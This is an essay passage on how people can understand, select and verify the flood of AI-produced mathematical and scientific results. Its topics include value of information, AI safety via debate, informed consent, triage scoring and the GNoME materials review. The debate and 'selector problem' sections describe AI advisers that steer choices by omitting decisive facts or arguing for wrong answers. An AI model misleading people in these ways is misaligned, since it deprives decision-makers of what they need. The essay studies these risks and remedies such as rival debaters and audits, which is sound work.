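People may fail to understand a set of results because there are too many, because the authors wrote them badly, or because the authors withheld something readers needed. All three problems occurred with AI-generated mathematics in 2026, and critics often raise them together. Only the first supports the argument that people would fall behind even with perfect explanations, which would by definition eliminate the other two.

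Bad writing was a problem even when there were few results. The August release contained only ten, and OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts, but many experts still grew frustrated reading them. Scientific American reports that, according to these experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Missing citations are unfair to the earlier authors and also slow readers down, because a specialist who recognises a known method can skip the pages that develop it.

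A week before the October release, AGMAI warned against write-ups so full of "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology" that hardly anyone can follow them. The group thought companies could easily improve their drafts by having a model rewrite them, though perhaps not to the standard mathematicians expect of one another. OpenAI had a person edit the manuscript on the zeta function for readability and has promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

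If better writing cut the hours per page from eight to one, the total for one reader per manuscript would fall from 144,400 hours to 18,050. But this explanation gain of 8 has the same limits as any other. If output doubled and the number of experts grew by 4% every year, it would delay the point at which experts fall behind by about 3.2 years.

Withholding the prompts and the full record of the model's attempts causes a different problem, because outsiders can't tell how much help the model had. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. His objection is about what the model can do, and someone could understand a proof without settling that question.

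Some of the missing material would, however, help readers understand the manuscripts. Mathematicians who prove something important normally travel to other universities to explain how they found the proof and answer questions. No one outside OpenAI could question the model that wrote the October manuscripts, and the summaries of its reasoning covered only ten families. OpenAI could remove this obstacle by publishing summaries for the other families and releasing the model, without anyone having to learn faster.

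The remaining problem is volume. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), based on a meeting of 32 mathematicians there on October 22 and 23, recommends connected and carefully selected collections of results, large collaborations with shared ways of tracking progress, and changes to academic incentives that would let departments reward a wider range of work. These measures would raise study capacity, and they might be enough if releases stayed about the same size. With one reader per manuscript, one release like October's each year would occupy between 12 and 96 full-time readers, and one each month would occupy between 144 and about 1,150.

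Whether better explanations can keep up with the volume of output depends on how fast that output grows, and two releases aren't enough to establish a growth rate. OpenAI went from ten results in August to 372 families in October, a 37-fold increase, but it chose what to publish and when, and it used a new model.

They do show how quickly a newer result can cover part of what a reader is still studying. A mathematician who began the 199-page manuscript on the day it appeared, and studied it for 40 hours a week, would have finished in five weeks at one hour a page, or in about nine months at eight hours a page. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which implies the manuscript's claim about the zeta function, came after six and a half weeks. At the slower pace, she would have read less than a fifth of the manuscript by then. Her effort would not have been wasted, because the manuscript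 also covers a larger group of related functions that the Riemann hypothesis does not address.

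## Explaining only what a decision depends on

A mathematician who wants to understand the 199-page manuscript on the zeta function has to work through it. But people often need a finding only to make a choice, and then they may have to understand just the facts that could change that choice. On this view, an official deciding whether to approve a new pesticide can choose just as well if she understands the few findings that could change her decision and ignores everything else AI systems have found out about it.

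Her study time would then depend on how many decisions she makes and how many facts each one depends on. A thousand more findings about the pesticide would not add to that time if none could change her decision. This approach doesn't help when no decision is pending, as with most new theorems, so people need another way to rank those results.

### What information is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of a piece of information by how much it improves a choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approving the pesticide pays 100 if it is safe and costs 300 if it isn't, that rejecting it pays 0, and that the official thinks it is safe with probability 0.8. Approval is worth

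0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

so she should approve. If somebody could tell her for certain whether the pesticide is safe, she would approve it in the good case and reject it in the bad one, and could expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Perfect information is therefore worth 80 − 20 = 60 to her, and no explanation can be worth more.

Most facts don't bring certainty. Approving the pesticide is better than rejecting it whenever the probability that it is safe is above 0.75. A test that correctly classifies 90% of safe products and 90% of unsafe ones would move her probability to 0.97 if the pesticide passed and 0.31 if it failed. She would reject it if it failed, so the test is worth 46. A fact that could only move the probability to 0.78 or 0.82 is worth nothing, because she would approve either way.

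*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the loss a person could avoid by using it optimally, and adds that people may misread information or give it the wrong weight. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this idea to explanations of how AI models behave. They distinguish the most anyone could gain from an explanation, the part of that gain a person's own judgement doesn't already provide, and the improvement when people actually receive the explanation. Only an experiment can measure this improvement, which may be zero even when the possible gain is large.

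### Building the explanation

To build such an explanation, someone lists the options, finds the facts that would reverse their ranking, explains those facts, and states how confident she is about everything else. Suppose there are 400 findings about the pesticide, and only two, both about residues in groundwater, could push the probability that it is safe below 0.75. She explains how strong the evidence for those two is, and says she is 95% confident that nothing in the other 398 would change the decision.

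Which facts matter depends on the available options. Suppose the official could also approve the pesticide for restricted use, which pays 50 if it is safe and costs 50 if it isn't. Restricted use is worth 30, more than full approval, and is the best option when the probability of safety is between 0.5 and about 0.83. Without this option, evidence that lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.7 would have led her to reject the pesticide, and evidence that raised it to 0.85 would have changed nothing. Now only the second would change her decision, by leading her to approve the pesticide fully.

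Examining the facts one at a time is also not enough. For example, two independent warning signs might each lower the probability from 0.8 to about 0.77. With only the original two options, neither sign alone would change the decision, but together they lower the probability to 0.74, and the official should reject. A set of 400 findings has 79,800 pairs, so whoever prepares the explanation has to know the subject well enough to see which ones to consider together.

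A contrastive explanation is short because it answers "Why this and not that?" Any explanation of a choice can be contrastive if it names the alternative, which philosophers call the foil. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The questioner may want to know why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why nobody else opened it. Each question needs a different answer, and people rarely say which they mean. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes using the answer the person expected as the foil, so that the explanation can directly address the gap in their reasoning.

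*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) confirms that contrastive explanations are significantly shorter, at least for programs that choose their actions by reasoning about beliefs and goals. They do not reliably improve understanding. The same paper describes a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which people who received contrastive explanations understood no more than those who received ordinary ones, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This is fairly encouraging for anyone who cares mainly about the decision. But *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) finds that how much people value contrastive explanations varies considerably with the situation and the person, so a short explanation that suits one official may not suit another.

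### Debate as a way to find the disputed point

Two AI systems that argue against each other could help find the facts a decision depends on. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that the systems take turns making short statements until a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the systems debate where someone should go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller never hears about the beaches or the average temperatures, because the debate has narrowed to whether the passport can arrive in time.

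All the possible arguments and replies form a tree, and a debate follows one branch of it. If the debaters take six turns in total and can choose among ten statements at each turn, there are a million possible debates, but the judge reads only six statements. Irving and colleagues argue that the branch is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, since each would have chosen a better argument if it had one.

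They also describe a debate about counting primes. Suppose one system claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. If its rival objects, the first system has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. The two numbers must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. The rival points to a wrong half, the first system splits that half in two, and they repeat this for about 20 rounds, until they disagree about a single number. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime.

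In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little a judge would have to read to settle a dispute about a computation. One debater writes out every step and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge needs 20 bits (zeros or ones) to learn which step is in dispute and 3 more to check it. A computation twice as long requires one more bit. If the computations behind AI results doubled in length every year, the judge's reading for each dispute would grow by one bit a year, which people could keep up with for a very long time.

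This is an impressive way to handle longer arguments, but it doesn't help with a growing number of them, since every new dispute needs a judge. The proof also assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never makes a mistake. The judge in the primes debate learns that 78,500 is wrong but nothing about why the primes are distributed as they are. Debate can give her a verified finding and the one fact that settled it, which may be enough for a decision but is not what mathematicians mean by understanding.

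### Debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments on people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges were non-experts from an online platform, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each judge picked a statement before and after the debate. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants in all.

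| What people judged | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question debated | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| A related question after the debate | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| The question put to a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| The question debated, by group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

So debate helped, and a single adviser didn't. But guessing would be right half the time, and with about a hundred people in each version, it is hard to tell 57.6% from that. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their figures are too weak to establish this. If it doesn't, people who learn only what one decision requires will have to start again for the next.

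Confidence was a useful guide to who was right. Among people who read a debate about a question before judging it, those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only slightly more than a quarter of the group.

Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Carro and colleagues show in their survey of the field that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but that without such an advantage it didn't consistently beat judges answering unaided.

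The comparison with a single adviser is also biased towards debate, because the researchers make the adviser defend the wrong answer in half the cases. An adviser who is usually right would do better, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions other researchers who have criticised the comparison. Still, the comparison shows what happens when people rely on one source that may be working against them.

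### Informed consent

Patients have to agree to an operation, but they don't have to learn surgery first. For decades, doctors have had to tell them enough to decide, and courts have had to settle how much is enough.

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who is small and has diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk. The baby's shoulders got stuck, the umbilical cord was blocked for up to twelve minutes, and he was born with cerebral palsy. A caesarean section would have avoided the injury.

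The Scottish courts rejected her claim, largely because a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replaced that standard with one based on the patient. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk of the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

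This is close to asking which facts could change the choice, though a patient can attach significance to a risk and still go ahead. As in the pesticide example, the size of a risk doesn't determine whether it matters. The court cited an Australian patient who faced a risk of blindness in one eye and was already blind in the other. It also held that a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" the patient can't be expected to grasp. The judges replied to the objection that consultations are too short for this by saying that a legal duty is necessary precisely so that hurried doctors stop and have the discussion.

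Patients often fail to understand even these limited explanations. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to take part in medical research. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they received, and 55% could name at least one risk. Understanding had not improved in 30 years. Some of the studies tested people months or years after they had consented, so some participants may have understood at the time and later forgotten.

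Patients also overestimate what they know. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes an Argentinian study in which 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test.

Explanations tailored to the decision seem to help. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* describes a project with 160 orthopaedic patients in which adding a form written for the particular operation raised measured understanding from 57% to 81% for one operation and from 58% to 82% for another. There is less evidence that simpler wording alone helps. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, the AI model GPT-4 lowered the reading level of consent forms from 15 medical centres by five school grades, but no study of such rewritten documents has shown that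 patients understood more. In a Korean study of liver surgery, reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower after an AI system edited them.

Patients giving consent have a single decision to make, and it matters a great deal to them, yet many still miss basic facts. Limiting an explanation to what the decision depends on saves time, but the person still has to understand what remains.

### The selector problem

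Montgomery's obstetrician told the court that she had not mentioned shoulder dystocia because she thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small. She also thought that almost any diabetic patient who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in mothers' interests. She was right that the information would change the decision, and she left it out for that reason.

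Anyone who selects the relevant facts can do the same. The selector has to know the omitted facts to judge that they don't matter. The listener can't confirm that judgment without studying those facts herself, which the explanation was supposed to spare her. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, she may comprehend everything she hears and still be unable to assess it critically.

A selector can steer the choice without saying anything false. In the pesticide example, he could leave out both warning signs and truthfully say of each that it would not change the decision on its own. He could also leave out the option of restricted use, and the official would approve the pesticide fully without knowing a better option existed. Wording matters too. *Improving risk communication* notes that people make different decisions when they see identical risk figures in different formats.

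The law of consent only partly controls who draws up the list of options. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains a later UK Supreme Court ruling that accepted professional practice determines whether an alternative treatment is reasonable. A doctor may not present only the treatment he prefers, but the patient chooses from a list that the profession has already narrowed.

AI advisers may make the problem worse as they improve. In the experiments in *Confirmation bias*, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. This made the judges less accurate, because the advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when the adviser was a person, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured relevant evidence.

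One remedy is to have rival selectors, so that each has a reason to bring up what the other omits. In a small early test by Irving and colleagues, two AI agents tried to convince a simple program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The program identified 88.9% of the digits correctly with the debate and 59.4% without it. But rivals only expose an omission if at least one of them knows the missing fact and gains by revealing it. Two companies that sell the same kind of pesticide might both prefer to leave out the groundwater. Two copies of one AI model, like the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment, may have the same gaps in knowledge. The method also assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say needs testing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four games in which debate was the most successful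 of the methods tested, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

People could also have a right to ask for more. Montgomery had told her obstetrician that she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked "specifically about exact risks", and the obstetrician said she would have answered if she had. The UK Supreme Court thought it unrealistic to expect questions from a patient who may not know that there is anything to ask about. Some patients also keep quiet out of fear, including 10% in a Canadian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe. AI systems might help patients who are afraid to ask. In a randomised trial described in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, patients who could ask a chatbot questions understood the risks of a heart examination significantly better than those who had the usual consent procedure with a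 doctor. But a chatbot can help a patient who has no idea what to ask only if it raises the matter itself, and then it is also selecting which facts to explain.

Finally, an independent expert could check a random sample of the omitted findings to see whether the official should have heard about them. This would deter a selector who routinely hides important facts, but a small sample will usually miss a single decisive omission. The expert could also examine one of the warning signs, correctly find that it would not have changed the decision, and never see the other. These remedies work better together, but none lets the official verify for herself that nothing important is missing.

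### Many small choices

Even an honest and competent selector can leave people with a poor grasp of the combined effect of their choices. Suppose an official approves 100 pesticides, each with the same payoffs as before and a 0.8 probability of being safe. Each approval has an expected value of 20, so together they have an expected value of 2,000. If the pesticides fail independently, the chance of an overall loss is only about 9%, and the loss would probably be modest. But if they all depend on one ingredient that is either safe or not, there is a 20% chance that they all fail, for a loss of 30,000.

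The shared ingredient makes no difference to any single decision. Each pesticide is still safe with probability 0.8 and approval is still worth 20, so by the value-of-information test, none of the 100 explanations should mention it. But it could be the most important fact for anyone deciding how much risk the country should take.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices, as long as they set the standards, keep the power to reject proposals, and deliberate about the most important decisions. An official could follow this advice by treating the whole set of pesticide approvals as a separate decision, with its own options and explanation. But she would first have to notice that the pesticides share an ingredient, and someone who explains them one at a time has no reason to tell her.

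## Choosing which results people study in depth

When no decision is pending, people could use triage, which means ranking new results by importance, studying a few thoroughly and leaving the rest. Supporters of this approach hope a field can stay competent while understanding only a small share of what AI systems produce.

Triage helps more when results differ more in importance, and it wouldn't help at all if every result mattered equally. Suppose the most important result of the year matters twice as much as the second, three times as much as the third, and so on, and experts have time to study 100. If 1,000 results appear that year, the top 100 are 10% of the results but account for 69% of the total importance. If yearly output then doubles every year for ten years, it reaches about a million results, and the top 100 are only 0.01% of them but still account for 36% of the importance.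 If experts can tell which 100 to pick, triage therefore greatly slows the decline in the share of importance they cover, but doesn't stop it.

### Four rules for findings nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap between what people have verified and what they understand:

1. Authors who report a result found by AI state whether anyone can explain why it holds.
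2. Authors whose argument relies on a finding nobody understands say so.
3. Funders pay for the work of understanding such findings, and institutions give researchers credit for it.
4. This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on human choices of direction.

Choosing a direction means deciding which questions to pursue and what the answers mean for people. For example, if an AI system found a way to wipe out a species of mosquito, people would have to decide whether to use it.

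The first two rules take little effort to follow and provide information needed to apply the fourth. Labels show which findings still need study, and declarations of dependence let people count how much depends on each finding. Heidari and Mohseni also think a false label is easy to catch, because a colleague can ask the authors to explain the result.

If a mistake about one finding would have serious consequences and another finding supports many later results, the fourth rule doesn't determine which to study first. It also doesn't account for how long each would take to study.

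### Scoring the results

A field could fill this gap by scoring each result. Its experts would estimate the expected loss from an error, which is the probability that the result is wrong times the harm the error would do. They would also count the results that depend on this one and estimate how many new ideas they would get from studying it. They would then convert all three into points and divide the total by the hours of study. Heidari and Mohseni's list does not include new ideas, but the Fields medallists who protested against mass-produced mathematics consider them the main reason to solve a hard problem.

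In the following invented example, each dependent result counts for 1 point and each new idea for 20.

| Result | Expected loss | Dependent results | New ideas | Total points | Study hours | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a famous conjecture, checked in Lean | 0.1% × 1,000 = 1 | 300 | 20 | 701 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Error bound used in bridge-design software | 1% × 5,000 = 50 | 120 | 1 | 190 | 100 | 1.9 |
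| Dosing rule for patients with kidney disease | 5% × 4,000 = 200 | 10 | 0 | 210 | 50 | 4.2 |

The famous proof has by far the most points but comes last because it takes so long to study. With 1,000 hours, experts could study either the proof alone or the other two results, with 850 hours left over. They would need to earn only a little over 0.35 points per hour in the remaining time for the second option to be better.

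The ranking depends on the weights. If a new idea counted for 200 points, the proof would come first with 4.3 points per hour, just ahead of the dosing rule. Mathematicians might well choose that weight, but a health ministry probably wouldn't. The score is useful mainly because it makes them argue openly about the weights.

The score should also count only the expected loss that study would prevent. If experts who studied the dosing rule would catch an error only half the time, the rule's score would fall to 2.2. Studying one result can also reduce the hours needed to learn a related one, so a field would have to recalculate its scores regularly.

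### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any person, contains far too many ideas to teach. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) selected a few of them. They searched the program's neural network for patterns that distinguished the moves it chose from worse ones it had considered. They treated each pattern as a possible chess concept and collected positions that illustrated it.

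They then applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in such positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% survived both filters.

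Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of the surviving concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, looked at AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they matched AlphaZero's choice in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before seeing the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

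In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop and later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Chess players learn early not to make such trades, and this one works only because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. The grandmaster missed the idea and played a more natural bishop move. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

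It is impressive that world champions learned anything from so few examples. But the study had no comparison group that practised on other puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Nobody taught them any of the rejected concepts either, so the experiment can't show that the filters chose better than chance. The grandmasters also learned to use the concepts more than to explain them, and even the researchers find it hard to say exactly what the positions for one concept have in common.

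The filters also used different criteria from the score. A concept passed if it was new and another AI system could learn it quickly, whether or not it would help anyone win many games.

### The review of the GNoME list

Chemists faced a much longer list in November 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind published the predictions of GNoME, an AI system that proposes new crystals. They claimed 2.2 million new structures and listed 384,870 of them as stable, which they described as a tenfold increase in known stable materials.

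In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) checked a tiny part of GNoME's output. They read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in a smaller database of its compounds, looking for obvious faults. They then drew ten entries at random from the full list and traced all ten to crystal structures that chemists already knew. The sample is small, but if fewer than 74% of the entries had such a match, a random sample of ten would all match less than 5% of the time.

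GNoME's most common fault was giving very similar atoms separate, fixed places in a crystal. Its calculations apply at absolute zero, where such an arrangement can look stable. At the temperatures where chemists make most compounds, the atoms usually mix at random, so the supposedly new crystal is a variant of a known one. More than 18,000 entries also contained radioactive elements that are available only in tiny amounts. Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the method promising and expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, though they hadn't found any. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic.

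Later work mostly supports the reviewers on the mixing of atoms. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) cites an estimate that 80–84% of GNoME's compounds would be disordered in this way, compared with 25–31% in the Materials Project, an older database. The paper promotes a competing database, so its comparison isn't neutral. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes an automatic search that linked only 0.73% of a large GNoME sample to known disordered crystals. But the search could find only recorded matches, and when the researchers inspected entries by hand, they could link many to plausible matches.

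Even counting successes in laboratory tests is hard. Researchers at one automated laboratory reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, but critics who re-examined the data concluded that none was new. The researchers later corrected the figure to 36 of 57 and explained that the targets were new to their prediction platform.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds from three other databases. Only eight formed an ordered crystal of the kind they sought, and chemists had already reported three of those. All eight were among the 11 candidates that met three simple conditions: a low predicted chance of disorder, lower energy than competing compounds, and stability against small vibrations. Chemists who applied these conditions could have skipped 23 of the 34 attempts and still made all eight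 crystals. However, the conditions came from the same 34 compounds, so they still need to be tested on new ones.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also compare earlier attempts by other groups. One group chose 16 candidates from a family of compounds that chemists understand well, and 15 of them formed. Another applied a similar method to sulfides and selenides, using combinations of elements that had no known compounds, and none of its 15 candidates formed. Experts may therefore select best where they already understand the most, which is a problem for triage in new areas. Smit and Garcia (2026) likewise argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI predictions lead to real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight.

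### Predicting which results will matter

Researchers have tested whether AI models can predict a paper's importance, using published papers whose later influence could be measured. *SciImpact* (2026) compares 11 language models on 215,928 pairs of papers. For each pair, the model had to identify the paper with more impact, based on several measures, including awards. A small model trained for the task did best on average and could compete with leading commercial models, so a field might not need an expensive system to produce a first ranking.

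Predictions help with triage only if they are available early. *MIRAI* (2026) points out that two well-known earlier methods relied on citations or similar data gathered years after publication, and one of them needed two years of citations. More recent methods try to predict impact from the title and abstract alone, so they could be used on the day a result appears.

Expert opinion may be least reliable for the most original work. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) measured how surprising the text of more than 2 million papers was to language models. Reviewers disagreed more about the surprising papers, and editors took longer to handle them. Zhang and Evans conclude that surprise can also help forecast a paper's influence. Ranking results by average reviewer score could therefore miss some of those most worth studying.

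Predicting which results matter can save experts a lot of time, even when the predictions are imperfect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 results matter, and a model flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. Experts who study the 108 flagged results will find 9 of the 10 that matter, with about a ninth of the work of studying all 1,000.

These studies mostly measure whether other researchers noticed a paper, which is a poor substitute for the first part of the score. A dosing rule that thousands of doctors follow could do enormous harm if wrong, even if hardly any scientists cited it. The models also learned from papers that people wrote and chose to publish, so they may do worse on results that machines produce in bulk.

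### How triage goes wrong

Fame can distort even a careful ranking. If two results are equally useful but newspapers cover only one, more people will read that one and build on it, so a year later it will have more dependent results and a higher score. Heidari and Mohseni cite evidence that it is harder for new ideas to get attention as fields publish more, which suggests that this problem will grow as machines produce more results.

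A result's importance can also take a long time to become clear. Euler's eighteenth-century theorem on remainders had little practical use until the 1970s, when it became part of the RSA encryption method. No scoring procedure could have predicted this, and a field that studied only high-scoring results would not have studied the theorem. Formal proofs and good records would let people return to a neglected result when its score rose, but they would also need someone who could still understand it.

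If everybody uses the same AI ranking, they will read the same things. Suppose 100 experts each have time for five results. If they all take the top five from one list, the field will understand five results very thoroughly, but everybody will miss any important result that the ranking misses. If they divide the work, the field could understand as many as 500. Heidari and Mohseni report that AI use is associated with a narrower range of topics across science, and that AI assistance makes people's ideas more alike. They regard this as evidence about current tools and think better ones might be designed to vary their suggestions. In the meantime, they want funders to keep a wide range of questions open.

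The most serious problem is that neglected areas lose the people who could judge them. It takes someone who knows the area to estimate how many new ideas a result will yield or how likely it is to be wrong. If nobody studies an area for ten years because its results score badly, its specialists retire without training successors, and nobody can tell when a result there deserves a high score. People would have to trust an AI system's estimate, which brings back the selector problem. Heidari and Mohseni's rules partly guard against this because they require funders to pay for understanding, and their wider proposals reward senior researchers for training students. But a funder who follows the priority rule strictly will give nothing to an area where no result looks urgent.

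### Studying some results at random

Fields could reduce these problems by setting aside some study time for randomly chosen results. A random sample shows what the whole output is like, as the ten GNoME entries did. It also tests the ranking. If experts find the random results as important as the top-ranked ones, the ranking does not identify the most important results and they should change it.

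A field that studies 600 results a year could choose 60 of them at random from all the results produced. If at least 5% of all results shared some serious fault, and readers could recognise it, there would be about a 95% chance of finding it. This is true whether AI systems produce a thousand results a year or a million. Checking the general quality of machine output therefore doesn't have to take more time as the output grows, unlike understanding a fixed share of it.

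Random sampling, however, is a poor way to find rare, crucial results. If one result in 1,000 is crucial, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including one. A sample can also reveal a common fault, but it doesn't identify the other results that have it, and a fault that affects 5% of a million results affects 50,000. Most study time should probably go to high-scoring results, but it is hard to say how much because that depends on how well the ranking works.

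To keep some expertise in every area, a field could draw a few results from each area instead of drawing them all from one pool. Studying five results a year from each of 100 areas, at 100 hours per result, would take 50,000 hours a year, or about 33 people studying full time. That number would rise only if the number of areas grew or the results became harder to study.

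## Spreading understanding across many specialists

When a field has a few experts in each of its areas, together they understand far more than any one of them could learn alone. Supporters of this approach argue that nobody has to understand everything, as long as someone understands each part and the others can question that person. Science already works largely like this, and they want it to continue when machines produce most of the results.

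### Knowing things through other people

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does. He also thinks it is often more rational for a layperson to rely on an expert than to work things out alone, because the layperson's own investigation would usually be worse.

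Hardwig's physicists had to divide the work because they had different skills. Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that even equally skilled scientists should not all follow the most promising approach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten chemists want to make a compound. If all ten use method A, they succeed 60% of the time. If only eight use it, they succeed 58% of the time, and the other two succeed with method B 20% of the time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.42 × 0.8, or about 66%, so the group does better by splitting up.

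Kitcher points out that ambition can produce such a split without anyone planning it. If all ten chemists use method A, each can expect 6% of the credit. If two of them switch to method B, those two can each expect about 7%, even if the two teams share the credit whenever both methods work. Kitcher's argument is about finding results, but it could apply to studying them too. If a field gives credit for explaining something new, researchers who want that credit have a reason to avoid the result that everybody else is reading.

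People can divide up work and still know more than their own part of it. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how a team on a US Navy ship works out its position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks and report the bearings by telephone. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and another draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. Sailors tend to move through these jobs in turn, so the sailor who draws the lines has usually taken bearings himself and can tell when one looks wrong.

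A crew could also follow the procedure correctly without anyone knowing why the lines have to cross at the ship's position. The crew would then have the empty kind of group understanding that Boyd warned about. To rule this out, Heidari and Mohseni require that people understand the parts and that the community can check and contest the whole.

### How much a group can cover

The number of findings that a field can cover is

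specialists × findings each can hold ÷ people who should share each finding

Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists who can each understand 200 findings, and five of them should understand each finding. Together they can cover 1,000 × 200 ÷ 5 = 40,000 findings. Twice as many specialists could cover 80,000. If the number of specialists grows by 4% a year, coverage takes about 18 years to double.

Specialists also retire, and their successors have to learn the same findings. At 100 hours per finding, learning 200 takes 20,000 hours. Spread over a 40-year career, that is 500 hours a year, a third of the 1,500 hours assumed earlier for full-time study. The field has to spend this time just to keep its coverage at 40,000 findings.

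Somebody also has to notice when a finding in one specialty matters to another. The number of pairs among n specialties is n(n − 1) ÷ 2. If the 1,000 specialists form 100 specialties of ten people, there are 4,950 pairs. If the field doubles to 2,000 people in 200 specialties, there are 19,900. Most pairs probably have little to do with each other, but if one in fifty needs a person who knows both specialties, the smaller field needs 99 such people, about a tenth of its members, and the larger one needs 398, about a fifth.

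The field could instead keep 100 specialties and put 20 people in each. That adds no pairs of specialties, but each specialty would cover 800 findings instead of 400, so a member who can learn 200 findings would know a quarter of her specialty instead of half. A growing field will therefore have either more boundaries between specialties or less shared knowledge within them.

### The classification of finite simple groups

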